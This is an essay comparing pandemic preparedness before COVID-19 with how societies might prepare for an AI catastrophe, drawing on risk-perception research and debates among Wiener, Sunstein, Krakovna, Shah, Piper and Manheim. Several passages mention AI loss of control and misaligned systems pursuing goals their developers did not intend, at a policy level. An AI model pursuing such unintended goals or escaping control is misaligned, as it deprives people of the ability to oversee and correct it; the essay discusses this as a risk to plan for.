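# Pandemic Preparedness Before COVID-19 as a Precedent for How Societies Treat AI Catastrophe

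## What dread, neglect and preparedness mean here

Pandemic preparedness is the work that governments, hospitals and international bodies do before an outbreak so that fewer people die in it. When COVID-19 spread around the world in early 2020, many governments had left much of this work undone, even though the danger had been well publicized. Steven Soderbergh's 2011 film *Contagion* showed a new respiratory virus killing millions. In 2015 Bill Gates warned in a TED talk that the world was not ready for the next outbreak, and 2.5 million people had watched the talk by the end of 2019, as Harford (2020) notes in *Why we fail to prepare for disasters*. The US government handed out 85 million N95 respirators (fitted masks that filter about 95% of airborne particles) during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never rebuilt the reserve. It had about 12 million usable ones left in March 2020, according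 to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*.

People now cite this history in arguments about artificial intelligence. Some researchers and public figures warn of an AI catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass deaths or worse, caused by misuse, accident or loss of human control. Others reply that people always overreact to frightening new technologies. Pandemics look like a case where people were frightened and still did too little, but whether they are depends on what counts as fear and what counts as too little.

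### Dread

In ordinary speech dread means strong fear, but psychologists who study risk use the word more narrowly. In the 1970s Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues began asking people to rate hazards on qualities other than the number of deaths, and Slovic's 1987 article "Perception of Risk", in *Science*, made dread the best known of the results. According to *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a 2021 review, a hazard scores high on dread when people see it as uncontrollable, fatal, involuntary, unfairly distributed, dangerous to future generations and potentially catastrophic. Researchers still use this approach. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, revisited the original 1978 survey, and Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 risks, including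 AI. To measure dread, the 2024 study asked whether people can reason about the risk calmly or have great dread of it.

Dread is a poor guide to how many people a hazard will kill. *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits* (Gregory and Mendelsohn, 1993) reanalyzed a classic set of ratings that Slovic and two colleagues had gathered. People's ratings of how risky a hazard was rose with the deaths one would expect from it, but their ratings of dread did not. If dread is unrelated to expected deaths, then learning that people dread a hazard is no reason to raise or lower one's estimate of the danger.

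### Neglect, and two ways to check for it

"Neglect" here means spending or capability well below what the expected loss, or a government's own stated requirement, would justify. Without a definition, the word could easily be applied to anything the speaker wants more money spent on. A hazard may fail one of these two tests and pass the other.

The expected-loss test starts from the expected annual loss, which is calculated by multiplying the probability of each event that might happen in a given year by its cost and adding up the results. A pandemic with a 1% chance of striking each year and a cost of $10 trillion adds $100 billion to the expected annual loss, even though it costs nothing in most years.

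Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017), in *Pandemic risk*, estimated the expected yearly deaths from pandemic influenza with a method from the insurance industry. They wrote *r*(*s*) for the probability that a pandemic of severity greater than *s* strikes in a given year, with severity measured in extra deaths per 10,000 people. The area under that curve, ∫*r*(*s*)d*s* from zero to infinity, is the average severity per year. They based the shape of the curve on six moderate pandemics since the 1700s, each of which killed between 0.03% and 0.08% of the world's population. For the severe end, they used insurance modelling that put the annual chance of an outbreak on the scale of 1918 between 0.5% and 1%. They estimated 0.93 expected deaths per 10,000 people per year from severe pandemics and 0.05 from moderate ones. In a world of about 7.35 billion people, that is about 720,000 expected deaths a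 year, nearly all from severe pandemics. Such pandemics are a tail risk, meaning that they are unlikely in any one year but would cause very large harm.

Fan and colleagues then put a money value on those deaths, based on what people demand to accept small increases in their own risk of dying. Their total was about $500 billion a year, or 0.6% of global income. Other estimates differ a good deal. *The Neglected Dimension of Global Security* (2016), by a commission convened by the US National Academy of Medicine, estimated a little over $60 billion a year, and earlier studies that counted only lost income averaged $80 billion. In January 2016 the economist Lawrence Summers, describing early results of his work with Fan and Jamison, spoke of a figure approaching $1 trillion. In the same remarks, *Global security and pandemic risk*, he applied what amounts to the expected-loss test, calling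 pandemics the issue with the highest ratio of seriousness to policy preparation in the global system.

Against these losses, donors gave $374 million in 2019 for pandemic preparedness in low- and middle-income countries, less than 1% of all health aid, according to the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation's *Investing in Pandemic Preparedness* (2020). Fan and colleagues estimate that those countries would suffer about 690,000 of the 720,000 expected deaths. The aid figure leaves out the countries' own spending, so it can't show by itself that preparedness was neglected.

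A large expected loss justifies large spending only if the spending would prevent enough of that loss. The National Academy of Medicine's commission proposed about $4.5 billion a year in additional spending. If the expected loss is $60 billion, that program breaks even by preventing 7.5% of it. If the loss is $500 billion, preventing 0.9% is enough. The eightfold disagreement over the size of the loss therefore matters less than it might seem. Whether preparedness has been neglected depends mainly on whether preparation works at least that well, which is an empirical question.

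The stated-requirement test compares what a government has with what it has declared necessary, which avoids putting a price on lives. The International Health Regulations, which the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed to in 2005, oblige each country to be able to detect and respond to outbreaks. A decade later, 67% of member states fell short by their own assessments, and the commission expected outside inspectors to find worse results.

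Masks are a looser example. Patel, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2017), in *Personal Protective Equipment Supply Chain*, cite an estimate that US health workers would need between 1.7 and 3.5 billion N95s in a severe influenza pandemic. Most of these writers were federal health officials, and one ran the Strategic National Stockpile, the US reserve of emergency drugs, masks and equipment. The 12 million respirators on hand in March 2020 were under 1% of even the lower number. That is a little hard on the stockpile, since hospitals also buy from the market. But routine US production was about 1.5 billion a year, other industries use N95s too, and a full year's output plus the whole reserve would still have missed the lower figure. An estimate by officials is weaker than a binding target, though the government's own auditors later reached a similar view of the reserve as a whole, as the title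 of HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023) makes plain. (HHS is the Department of Health and Human Services.)

The weakness of this test is that a government can pass it by setting itself low requirements, or none. The test may also be unusable for new hazards, because nobody has yet written requirements for them.

### Preparedness

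Preparedness means money, stocks, plans, trained people and tested procedures that are in place before the emergency. The timing matters because governments often spend freely once an outbreak has begun. The US had over $6 billion available for its response to the 2009 influenza pandemic, according to *Influenza Pandemic* (2011) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Health aid to poorer countries for COVID-19 reached $37.8 billion in two years, 810% more than all the aid for pandemic preparedness between 2000 and 2019, according to IHME's *The Lancet: Global health financing hits record high* (2023). That implies preparedness aid totaled only about $4 billion over those twenty years.

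Money spent after an outbreak begins buys less than money spent beforehand. When US hospitals rushed to order N95s in the spring of 2009, Patel and colleagues report, the orders created a backlog of two to three years. Stockpiling supplies isn't enough on its own, either. Some hospitals that received respirators from the federal stockpile that year got models on which their staff had not been fit-tested, and an N95 that doesn't seal to the face gives much less protection. During the Ebola scare of 2014, many hospitals found that they had at most three days' supply of the hoods and coveralls needed to care for one patient, and training staff to put them on and take them off used up more.

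Preparedness also decays as drugs and masks expire and people change jobs, so a judgment of neglect applies only to a particular time. Peter Sands, who chaired the National Academy of Medicine's commission, speaks of "cycles of panic and neglect", a phrase that Brookings' *Preparing for pandemics such as coronavirus* (2020) also uses. In these cycles, funding surges during an outbreak and falls once the disease fades from the news. A country might therefore pass both tests one year and fail them five years later, even though the underlying risk hasn't changed.

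### Fear and provision are different things

Dread is a feeling and neglect is a shortfall in provision. Nothing prevents a hazard from having both, and all four combinations occur.

| | Over-provided | Under-provided |
|---|---|---|
| **Dreaded** | Anthrax attack | Severe pandemic, before 2020 |
| **Not dreaded** | Interruption of oil imports | Return of malaria after successful control |

GAO found that from 2015 to 2021 the US government committed nearly $5 billion in stockpile funds, excluding COVID-19 money, to medical countermeasures, mostly for anthrax and smallpox. That was generous compared with the stockpile's supply of masks. Whether it was too much depends on the chance of an attack, which nobody can estimate with much confidence. Oil is a clearer case of over-provision, at least when measured against the stated requirement. Members of the International Energy Agency must hold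 stocks worth 90 days of net imports, and in the late 2010s the US government's reserve alone held well over that, even though few people dread an oil shortage as opposed to worrying about it.

Malaria belongs in the bottom right corner because people stop noticing it when control efforts succeed. Brookings counts 75 resurgences in 61 countries between the 1930s and the 2000s. Most followed the withdrawal of funding once the disease seemed under control.

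The pandemic cell is the contested one. The evidence that societies under-provided for pandemics is fairly strong on either test. It is much less clear whether the public and its leaders dreaded pandemics in the psychologists' sense or just enjoyed films about them, and a good deal of the argument about AI depends on the answer.

### From 1918 to January 2020

The main events, in order:

- 1918: An influenza pandemic begins that kills roughly 50 million people.
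- 1957: A new influenza strain, the "Asian flu", causes a second pandemic.
- 1968: The "Hong Kong flu" causes a third.
- 1976: The US government vaccinates more than 40 million people against a swine influenza that never spreads.
- Fiscal year 1999: Congress first funds the national stockpile, according to HHS Office of Inspector General's *Audit of ASPR's Operation of the Strategic National Stockpile*.
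- 2003: SARS, a disease from a previously unknown coronavirus, reaches more than two dozen countries before health authorities contain it.
- 2005: WHO members adopt the revised International Health Regulations, and the US publishes a national strategy for pandemic influenza.
- 2006: The US buys 104 million N95 respirators and 52 million simpler face masks for the stockpile.
- 2009: H1N1 "swine flu" becomes the first pandemic in over four decades and proves milder than planners had feared.
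- 2011: *Contagion* opens in cinemas.
- 2014: Ebola spreads through West Africa and goes on to kill about 11,300 people by 2016.
- 2015: Gates gives the TED talk; MERS, caused by another coronavirus, breaks out in South Korea.
- January 2016: The National Academy of Medicine's commission publishes its findings.
- October 2016: The British government rehearses an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus.
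- 2017: Governments and foundations launch the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development.
- 2018: Control of the US stockpile passes from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to another office in the health department.
- Late 2019: The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which WHO and the World Bank had set up, warns of a cycle of panic and neglect.
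- January 30, 2020: WHO declares the new coronavirus an international emergency.

### The question about AI

The case for discounting fears of AI catastrophe draws on research on dread. People tend to fear human-made hazards more than natural ones. They also fear plane crashes more than heart disease, which kills hundreds of thousands more people, but one at a time. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, written for journalists, uses such traits to explain what it calls excessive fear of pesticides and industrial chemicals. An AI catastrophe would be human-made, sudden, enormous and out of anyone's control, and the technology is new. On this argument, we should expect people to exaggerate the risk, and the present alarm is probably another example of excessive fear.

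People who cite the pandemic record as a counterexample point out that pandemics had several of the same traits and had been a common subject of novels and films for decades. Anyone who concluded in 2015 that the danger must be overblown because it was so common in films would have been wrong.

This reply shows less than it seems to. "People exaggerate the danger" may mean that they overestimate its probability or that society spends too much on it, and the pandemic record is mostly evidence about spending. A public can overestimate a risk while its government prepares too little for it. A single counterexample also refutes only the claim that dreaded hazards are always exaggerated, which few careful skeptics would make, and leaves open whether they tend to be.

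The two tests are also hard to run on AI directly. Fan and colleagues had three centuries of influenza to calibrate against, but there has been no AI catastrophe to count, so expert judgment has to stand in. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nobody takes further precautions, though "catastrophic" could mean either $100 billion in damage or a million deaths. Experts as well as laypeople are worried, then, but this doesn't show that the worry is well founded, since experts may feel dread too.

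People look for a precedent because there is no record of AI catastrophes. They have to ask which past hazards AI resembles, and whether pandemics are typical of how societies treat the dangers they dread or an exception that came to mind because it went so badly.

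## Four views on whether pandemics are the right precedent for AI

People who compare AI with pandemics draw different lessons. Some think the pandemic record shows that fear doesn't protect a society, and they expect the same with AI. Others think fear usually leads governments to do too much. A third group thinks governments do prepare, but for the wrong event, and a few people doubt that the comparison predicts much. These writers were mostly not responding to one another, and several accept parts of more than one view.

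### Dread does not protect

People learn to control many hazards through small, repeated losses. When too many boats fish the same waters, catches fall, prices rise and people have a reason to agree on limits. Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, thinks rare catastrophes are different because they come without such losses. In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) named three causes of neglect. People judge an event's likelihood by how easily they can recall an example, and nobody can recall a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet (unavailability). Their concern doesn't keep pace with the number of victims (mass numbing). And the threat of lawsuits or prosecution restrains people less when the harm would be far more than they could pay for, or would stop the courts from functioning (underdeterrence).

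The public tends to worry more than experts do about hazards that people have experienced and that get a lot of attention. Wiener expects the public to worry less than experts about rare catastrophes. The usual argument for precaution is that the danger is uncertain, but Wiener thinks the better argument is that nobody gets to learn from the mistake after such a catastrophe.

Applied to AI, the view runs like this:

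1. Societies learn to control a hazard mainly by suffering from it repeatedly.
2. Catastrophes are too rare to teach them in time.
3. Expert warnings, novels and films don't make up for the missing experience.
4. An AI catastrophe would be the first of its kind.
5. So governments will probably do too little to prevent one.

People cite pandemics to support premise 3, but pandemics don't fit premise 2 well. By 2020, influenza pandemics had struck four times in about a century, and SARS had shown what a new coronavirus could do, so lack of experience can't be the whole reason governments were unprepared. In one way this makes the record more discouraging for AI, because governments failed despite having experience they will lack with AI. But it also means that something other than Wiener's mechanism may have caused the failure.

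Wiener's account also differs from the popular version of this view in holding that the public was never frightened enough. In the popular version, everyone was terrified of pandemics and governments neglected them anyway. In a 2005 book review, which already used the phrase "tragedy of the uncommons", Wiener remarked that Hollywood's asteroid collisions make such disasters seem silly to the public. If *Contagion* had the same effect, people didn't dread pandemics, and we can't tell from the record whether dread protects anyone. He also conceded in the review that the psychology is mixed, because Paul Slovic, Elke Weber and others had found that people sometimes overstate rare, dreaded risks and neglect routine ones.

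COVID-19 itself prompted a different argument for the same conclusion. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, Victoria Krakovna (2020), an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, pointed out that most governments had missed the kinds of chances that a "slow takeoff", or gradual arrival of advanced AI, would offer. Paul Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This should be easier to handle than a sudden takeoff because people would have time to learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree that there is a problem. Governments had dealt with SARS before COVID-19, but most didn't adapt its lessons to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western governments also had at least a month to buy protective equipment and build up testing while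 the disease was spreading in China. As late as March 2020, people were still calling it "just like the flu", so anyone who wanted to act in time had to do so before there was a consensus and risk looking hysterical.

Krakovna argues that if governments wouldn't buy masks, which are cheap, to prepare for a danger as tangible as a pandemic, they are unlikely to do better with AI, whose dangers are harder to picture. Krakovna concludes that a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improve.

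Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment, was among the readers who objected in the comments. Shah thought COVID-19 had brought many problems nobody had faced before, such as worldwide shortages of supplies, but expected the causes of misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) to look much the same in weak systems as in powerful ones. Shah argued that most institutions had taken about two months to act, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough for AI if the relevant people have years. Shah added that AI safety researchers hope to prevent the failure altogether, so the fair comparison is with efforts to stop pandemics from starting.

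Shah partly conceded the point about novelty when another commenter replied that governments had also failed at familiar, well-understood tasks. The point about time seems stronger when measured against the record, though Shah admitted that AI might never produce an acute crisis like the one that finally made governments act in March 2020. Someone else objected that a sudden virus outbreak is more like a fast takeoff. Krakovna answered that the rushed response in 2020 does resemble a takeoff lasting months, but that a slow takeoff should be compared to the general state of readiness before 2020. If so, the years before the pandemic provide more evidence about AI than the pandemic itself.

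Krakovna revisited the post after the Omicron variant had spread and was slightly more hopeful. Governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which suggests that institutions improve with practice, at least when the new warning resembles an old one. *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, a later post by another writer who had seen more of the pandemic, forecasts a middling response to AI, neither very competent nor disastrous, and concludes that people in AI safety worry too much. A reader replied that a middling response might still get everyone killed. The objection is fair, because the outcome depends on how good a response the hazard demands as well as on how well governments respond.

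### Two claims that people run together

People who cite pandemics against AI skeptics often claim both that public dread of AI is no evidence that people overrate the risk and that societies will under-prepare for AI, but neither claim follows from the other.

The claim about dread concerns how much one should learn from other people's alarm. In terms of odds:

odds(real, given dread) = odds(real) × P(dread | real) / P(dread | exaggerated)

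"Real" here means that the hazard is about as large as the people who dread it believe, and "exaggerated" means that it is much smaller. If people dread exaggerated hazards as often as real ones, the fraction equals 1 and their dread is no evidence either way. If they dread exaggerated hazards more often, the fraction falls below 1 and the skeptics are right to discount the alarm. Pandemics are at most one case of a real hazard that people dreaded, so they help estimate only the top of the fraction. Estimating the bottom would require checking how many of the hazards that turned out to be minor had been dreaded, and a list of neglected disasters includes no such hazards. Gregory and Mendelsohn's finding about dread and expected deaths is better evidence than any single case because it covers many hazards, but it falls far short of showing that the danger from AI is large.

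Defenders of the forecast that societies will under-prepare for AI catastrophe have to identify what caused the neglect of pandemics and show that the same causes apply to AI. They don't have to show that anyone dreaded pandemics or that AI catastrophe is likely. Someone who thinks the risk is small can still expect governments to spend less than even a small risk would justify, while someone who thinks it is large might expect a strict response after the first serious accident.

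### Dread causes overreaction

Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, has written a great deal about the opposite problem. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he argued that when a risk arouses strong emotion, people think about how bad the outcome would be and largely ignore how unlikely it is. He often cites an experiment in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful but not dangerous electric shock. The median answer was $7 for a 1% chance of the shock and $10 for a 99% chance. For the same chances of a $20 penalty, the medians were $1 and $18. If avoiding a near-certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about ten cents, so by that standard people overpaid roughly seventyfold.

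Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, ran a similar experiment on arsenic in drinking water. Harvard law students who read a neutral description said they would pay an average of $59 to remove a one-in-a-million cancer risk and $241 to remove a risk ten times as large. When the description was gruesome, the averages were $212 and $250. Each group had only 13 to 20 students and nobody paid real money, so the exact figures don't mean much, but the pattern matches the shock experiment.

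People also react more strongly when someone else created the risk. Zeckhauser and Sunstein cite a study in which people judged radiation from nuclear waste far more threatening than an identical risk from radon gas, which seeps into basements naturally. The difference in outrage affected people's judgments about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Since companies build AI systems, the public may well react to AI as it does to nuclear waste.

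Governments share the bias because officials answer to frightened voters, feel the same fear and get credit for acting. The main example in the 2009 paper is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A presidential commission expected the leak to cause less than one case of cancer. Zeckhauser and Sunstein nevertheless blame the accident for halting construction of new US nuclear plants for 30 years, and they think the coal and oil plants built instead surely did more harm. (Utilities had already cut back reactor orders in the mid-1970s, so the accident was not the only cause.) Zeckhauser and Sunstein add that *The China Syndrome*, a film about a narrowly avoided nuclear disaster, came out the same month as the accident and made the danger easy to imagine. Wiener, by contrast, thought films made asteroids look silly.

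Stephen Breyer described how such reactions become entrenched in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), written shortly before he joined the US Supreme Court. Public alarm leads Congress to pass strict, detailed laws. Regulators facing scientific uncertainty then make cautious assumptions, which produce frightening estimates, and the public grows more alarmed and less trusting. Breyer thought that agencies spent huge sums on removing the last traces of small hazards while larger ones went unaddressed. In one case he had presided over, the parties fought over $9.3 million of extra cleanup at a waste dump. The cleanup would have made the soil safe for children to eat on 245 days a year instead of 70, although the site was a swamp where no children played.

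For AI, the argument would be:

1. When an outcome is vivid and frightening, people attend to how bad it would be and pay little attention to how likely it is.
2. Voters then demand protection, and officials gain by supplying it.
3. An AI catastrophe is vivid, frightening and very unlikely.
4. So governments will probably do too much about it, and the rules will be hard to undo.

Several writers have made parts of this case. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* traces fears of AI to nuclear war and the long series of films that followed it. *Panic about overhyped AI risk*, a 2023 opinion piece, criticizes a media panic in which prominent people vaguely liken misaligned AI to pandemics, and warns that it could lead to simplistic regulation. Others think nuclear power is a better precedent than disease. According to *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, an essay on the Effective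 Altruism Forum, US regulators tightened the rules on nuclear power until new plants no longer made economic sense, and research suffered worldwide. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* replies to the argument that governments would ignore an AI disaster, since they went back to ignoring pandemics after COVID-19 killed millions. It finds a much more relevant precedent in nuclear power, where scientists had for years dismissed activists' warnings as the mistakes of non-experts.

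The argument's weak point is the phrase "very unlikely" in premise 3. Probability neglect means that people respond similarly to small and large probabilities. People therefore do too much about small risks and too little about large ones, as Zeckhauser and Sunstein acknowledge in a footnote. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in a million, their theory predicts overreaction. If it is above 10%, as the experts in MIT's survey thought for most of the AI risks they rated, it predicts that even a frightened public will demand too little protection.

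Some skeptics answer that nobody knows the probability. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. But anyone who considers the estimates worthless can't also claim that the risk is tiny, and without that claim they have no grounds for calling the reaction excessive. Narayanan and Kapoor also defend the principle that governments shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. According to a reply in Lawfare, this principle would invalidate a large share of existing law if taken seriously.

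Sunstein ran into the same difficulty with COVID-19. In a column for Bloomberg Opinion in early 2020, he wrote that nobody could yet specify the size of the threat but that many people were "more scared than they have any reason to be", and he blamed probability neglect. A writer at UnHerd asked how he could know that people were exaggerating a risk whose size nobody could specify, and added that overreacting is rational when a danger is uncertain and multiplies. Sunstein was right that, on the day he wrote, most people in North America and Europe were unlikely to catch the disease, but he was wrong to treat that day's risk as a guide to a process that was growing exponentially. This error doesn't refute the experiments, but it shows how easily an observer who expects overreaction can see it where there is none.

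Sunstein also recognizes that people sometimes underreact to risks. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, a New Republic piece on Hurricane Sandy, he explained that some people ignore official warnings because they think they are immune, remember earlier false alarms, or hate thinking about the worst case. Zeckhauser and Sunstein likewise say that people neglect a risk when no example comes to mind. So Sunstein and Wiener agree about most of the psychology. They would differ over AI only if they disagreed about whether people can readily picture an AI catastrophe, as they could a reactor accident in 1979, or find it too remote to worry about.

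### Governments prepare, but for the wrong event

Both of these views treat preparation as a quantity, of which a society can have too much or too little. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, are more concerned with what governments prepare for. They describe the usual method as "predict-then-act", in which officials rank emergencies by likelihood and impact and then get ready for the ones at the top. Britain had put an influenza pandemic at the top of its risk register from 2008 to 2020, and then faced a coronavirus that people without symptoms could pass on. The argument for AI is:

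1. Governments prepare for the particular emergencies they predict.
2. Preparations for one scenario rarely work well in another.
3. AI is very hard to predict. Experts disagree enormously about timing, new abilities can emerge abruptly, and nobody can list all the ways in which systems might fail.
4. So even a government that takes AI seriously will probably be unready for the emergency that comes.

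A government in this position could meet every requirement it had set itself and still fail. Spending more on the same plan wouldn't help much. Fear can make things worse by narrowing the range of events that officials consider. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 US national planning scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities that officials derived from them.

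Something similar may be happening with AI and biology. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* cites two specialists, Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, who welcome AI companies' work on pandemics but think the companies concentrate too much on a lone terrorist with a virus and too little on states, terrorist groups, chemical weapons and explosives. Mauroni takes this focus as a sign of excessive fear, but it could equally be a sign that the companies are preparing for too few kinds of events.

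Mengesha and colleagues propose planning around what a government must be able to do, which doesn't require judging which scenario is most likely. They consider four kinds of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, and AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks. For each kind, they choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and collect a scenario for each of the eight combinations. They then assess a list of government capabilities, such as containing a model that is already in use, against each scenario. They judge whether the capability applies, whether a government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They also score its effectiveness (*E*) and its harmful side effects (*X*) from 1 to 3. A government can then search for the capabilities that suit its aims. Under the "no-regret" rule, for instance,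 it counts the scenarios in which a capability applies with *E* ≥ 2 and *X* ≤ 2.

In a pilot, the team rated 13 of 65 capabilities. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules they tried. In some loss-of-control scenarios, up to 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so a single gap would defeat the response. The team supplied all the ratings itself, at most two per capability, so these results only illustrate the method. The team also expects any broad set of scenarios to produce far more demands than a government can afford to meet, and choosing among them will bring back some of the guesswork about likelihood.

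People who hold this view can still borrow from pandemic planning. In *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, published in Georgetown Security Studies Review, AI policy researcher Akash Wasil recommends copying features of the White House pandemic office that Congress created after COVID-19, including its drills, its role in deciding which agency does what, and its direct line to the president. These features would be useful in many kinds of emergency. He accepts that scientists understand pathogens much better than they understand advanced AI, and that AI threats are more varied.

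The argument's strength depends on premise 2. An antiviral drug for influenza does nothing against a coronavirus, but masks and laboratory staff are useful against both. If most of what governments lacked in 2020 would have been useful against both viruses, they had prepared too little, and the choice of scenario mattered less than Mengesha and colleagues suppose.

### The comparison predicts little

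Kelsey Piper, a journalist who has warned about AI for years, was struck in 2023 by how suddenly the subject had caught on. In *Why we're scared of AI and not scared enough of bio risks*, written for Vox, she observed that researchers were still making pathogens more dangerous and that hardly anyone seemed to mind. She found this odd because only a few laboratories do such work, so it should be easier to stop than AI development. Piper also wrote that the US invaded two countries and permanently changed air travel after the September 11 attacks killed about 3,000 people, but did almost nothing to prevent another pandemic after COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans. Her explanation, which she calls unsatisfying, is that much depends on chance. If someone had caught the hijackers in time, or if other people had held key posts when COVID-19 began, policy might look entirely different.

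David Manheim, who works on both kinds of risk, reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little and have evolved defenses, whereas AI could do harm through computer networks, infrastructure, markets or politics. Ways to limit pandemics are well explored and a treaty bans biological weapons, while ways to limit AI risks are mostly theoretical. Doctors and laboratories know what they must report and to whom, and Manheim found no equivalent for AI.

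Some of these contrasts need correcting. Manheim puts global health funding at tens of trillions of dollars a year, but total world health spending is only about $10 trillion, and very little of that goes to pandemic preparedness. Manheim also wrote about reporting when the European Union's AI Act was new, but Mengesha and colleagues now list mandatory reporting of serious AI incidents among the measures governments are taking.

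Put together, the case is:

1. How strongly a society reacts to a catastrophe depends heavily on accidents of timing, personnel and publicity.
2. AI also differs from disease in what it can damage, how well people understand it and what controls already exist.
3. So the way societies treated pandemics says little about how they will treat AI.

Piper and Manheim give different reasons for doubting the pandemic precedent. If Piper is right, no precedent will help much, and nuclear power is as poor a guide as pandemics. If Manheim is right, a hazard more like AI might be a better guide.

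Piper's main contrast has a less random explanation. Terrorists attack on purpose and the images are hard to forget, so Sunstein's theory predicts a stronger reaction to them than to a virus. Piper herself suggests that the US neglected later preparedness because the restrictions of 2020 had become so unpopular. Friedman, in a paper on Americans' divergent reactions to risk, notes that many scholars attribute the mismatch between public priorities and actual danger to bias and ignorance. If they are right, the mismatch follows a pattern and may be predictable. Chance probably affects when a hazard gets attention more than how people then react to it.

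Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected to Manheim's whole approach. Byrnes argued that nobody can judge whether two things are alike in general by adding up their similarities and subtracting their differences. He and Manheim have very similar hearts, for example, but perhaps quite different tastes in films. A difference matters only if it breaks the particular inference that someone is drawing. Someone might cite how little the world did after COVID-19 as evidence that it might under-invest in protection even after an AI disaster. Byrnes thought that saying biology and AI are different does not answer that argument.

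Manheim replied that people do use the comparison carelessly, and that those who explain AI risk to the general public should stop using it as a shortcut. He suggested that a narrower title might address Byrnes's concern, but Byrnes also objected to the post's thesis. Manheim accepted some specific uses, such as citing COVID-19 to show why one must act early against something that grows exponentially, but still opposed sweeping claims, such as that governments should regulate AI the way they regulate pathogens.

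Byrnes's test is a good one, and under it most of the differences Manheim lists support the forecast of neglect. If societies under-prepared for a hazard that scientists understood, with established rules and agencies in place, then the lack of those things for AI is a reason to expect worse. The same differences do undermine the idea that the tools of pandemic control will work on AI. Undermining the forecast of neglect would take another kind of difference, such as two that Manheim does not list. Companies make AI deliberately, so there is someone to blame and regulate, and people who use AI every day are less likely to forget about it than about a disease that has gone away.

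### The questions that divide them

Some of the disagreement is about facts, and the history of pandemics can settle part of it.

- Did the public dread pandemics before 2020, or did mostly experts worry? Anyone who says that dread failed to protect people needs a frightened public. Wiener's theory leads one to expect a fairly calm one.
- What did governments do when they were frightened? Costly action against a threat that never arrived would support Sunstein and Breyer. If fear produced sensible measures that later lapsed, then fear does work, but not for long.
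- What did governments neglect? A general shortage of money and supplies would fit Wiener's account. Generous spending on a few scenarios and little on the rest would fit Mengesha and colleagues'.
- Would the preparations that experts asked for have helped against COVID-19? If not, governments that ignored the advice lost less than it seems, and predicting the wrong event was the more serious failure.
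- Why did readiness lapse? Causes that recur from one country and decade to the next can be looked for in AI policy. If the reasons were mostly accidents, Piper is right and there is little to look for.
- Can people learn about AI catastrophe from smaller failures? Krakovna and Shah both hoped so, though Krakovna doubted that institutions would take the chance. Wiener's argument is weaker for any hazard that gives useful warnings.
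- How likely is an AI catastrophe? Sunstein's argument yields a prediction of overreaction only if the probability is very low, and no amount of pandemic history will show whether it is.

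## How widely pandemics were feared before 2020

Years of polling on infectious disease before 2020 came closer to showing the fairly calm public that Wiener would expect than a terrified one. People who say the public was terrified of pandemics usually point to the many films and novels about plagues.

### Films, novels and games

Films, novels and games about pandemics were popular before 2020. *Outbreak* (1995), in which an Ebola-like virus reaches a California town, took about $190 million in cinemas worldwide, and *Contagion* took about $136 million. Stephen King's *The Stand* (1978), about a virus that escapes from an army laboratory, became a television series in 1994. Emily St. John Mandel's novel *Station Eleven* (2014), set twenty years after a flu has killed almost everyone, had sold about 1.5 million copies by 2020. *Plague Inc.*, a phone game in which players design a disease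 to wipe out humanity, had more than 100 million downloads before COVID-19 appeared.

These audiences were large but not extraordinary. *Contagion* earned about a tenth as much as the last Harry Potter film, which came out the same year. Its US earnings of $76 million, at an average ticket price of about $8, equal about 9.5 million tickets, or one for every 33 Americans. And people who design a virus in a game for fun aren't showing much dread.

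Fear seems to draw people to pandemic stories at least as much as it results from them. The developer of the game *Plague Inc.* said in January 2020 that more people played it whenever there was an outbreak. The film *Contagion* ranked 270th among Warner Bros.' older titles in December 2019 and second a few months later.

There is little research on whether such stories change how people see the risk. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans after the release of the 2004 climate disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow* and found that those who had seen it were more worried about climate change, though worried people may also have been more likely to see it. Only about a tenth of adults had seen the film, so it can't have changed national opinion much. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Coltan Scrivner and colleagues surveyed 310 people and found that fans of zombie, apocalypse and alien-invasion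 films reported having been better prepared. This was a correlation in a small sample, and participants rated their own preparedness.

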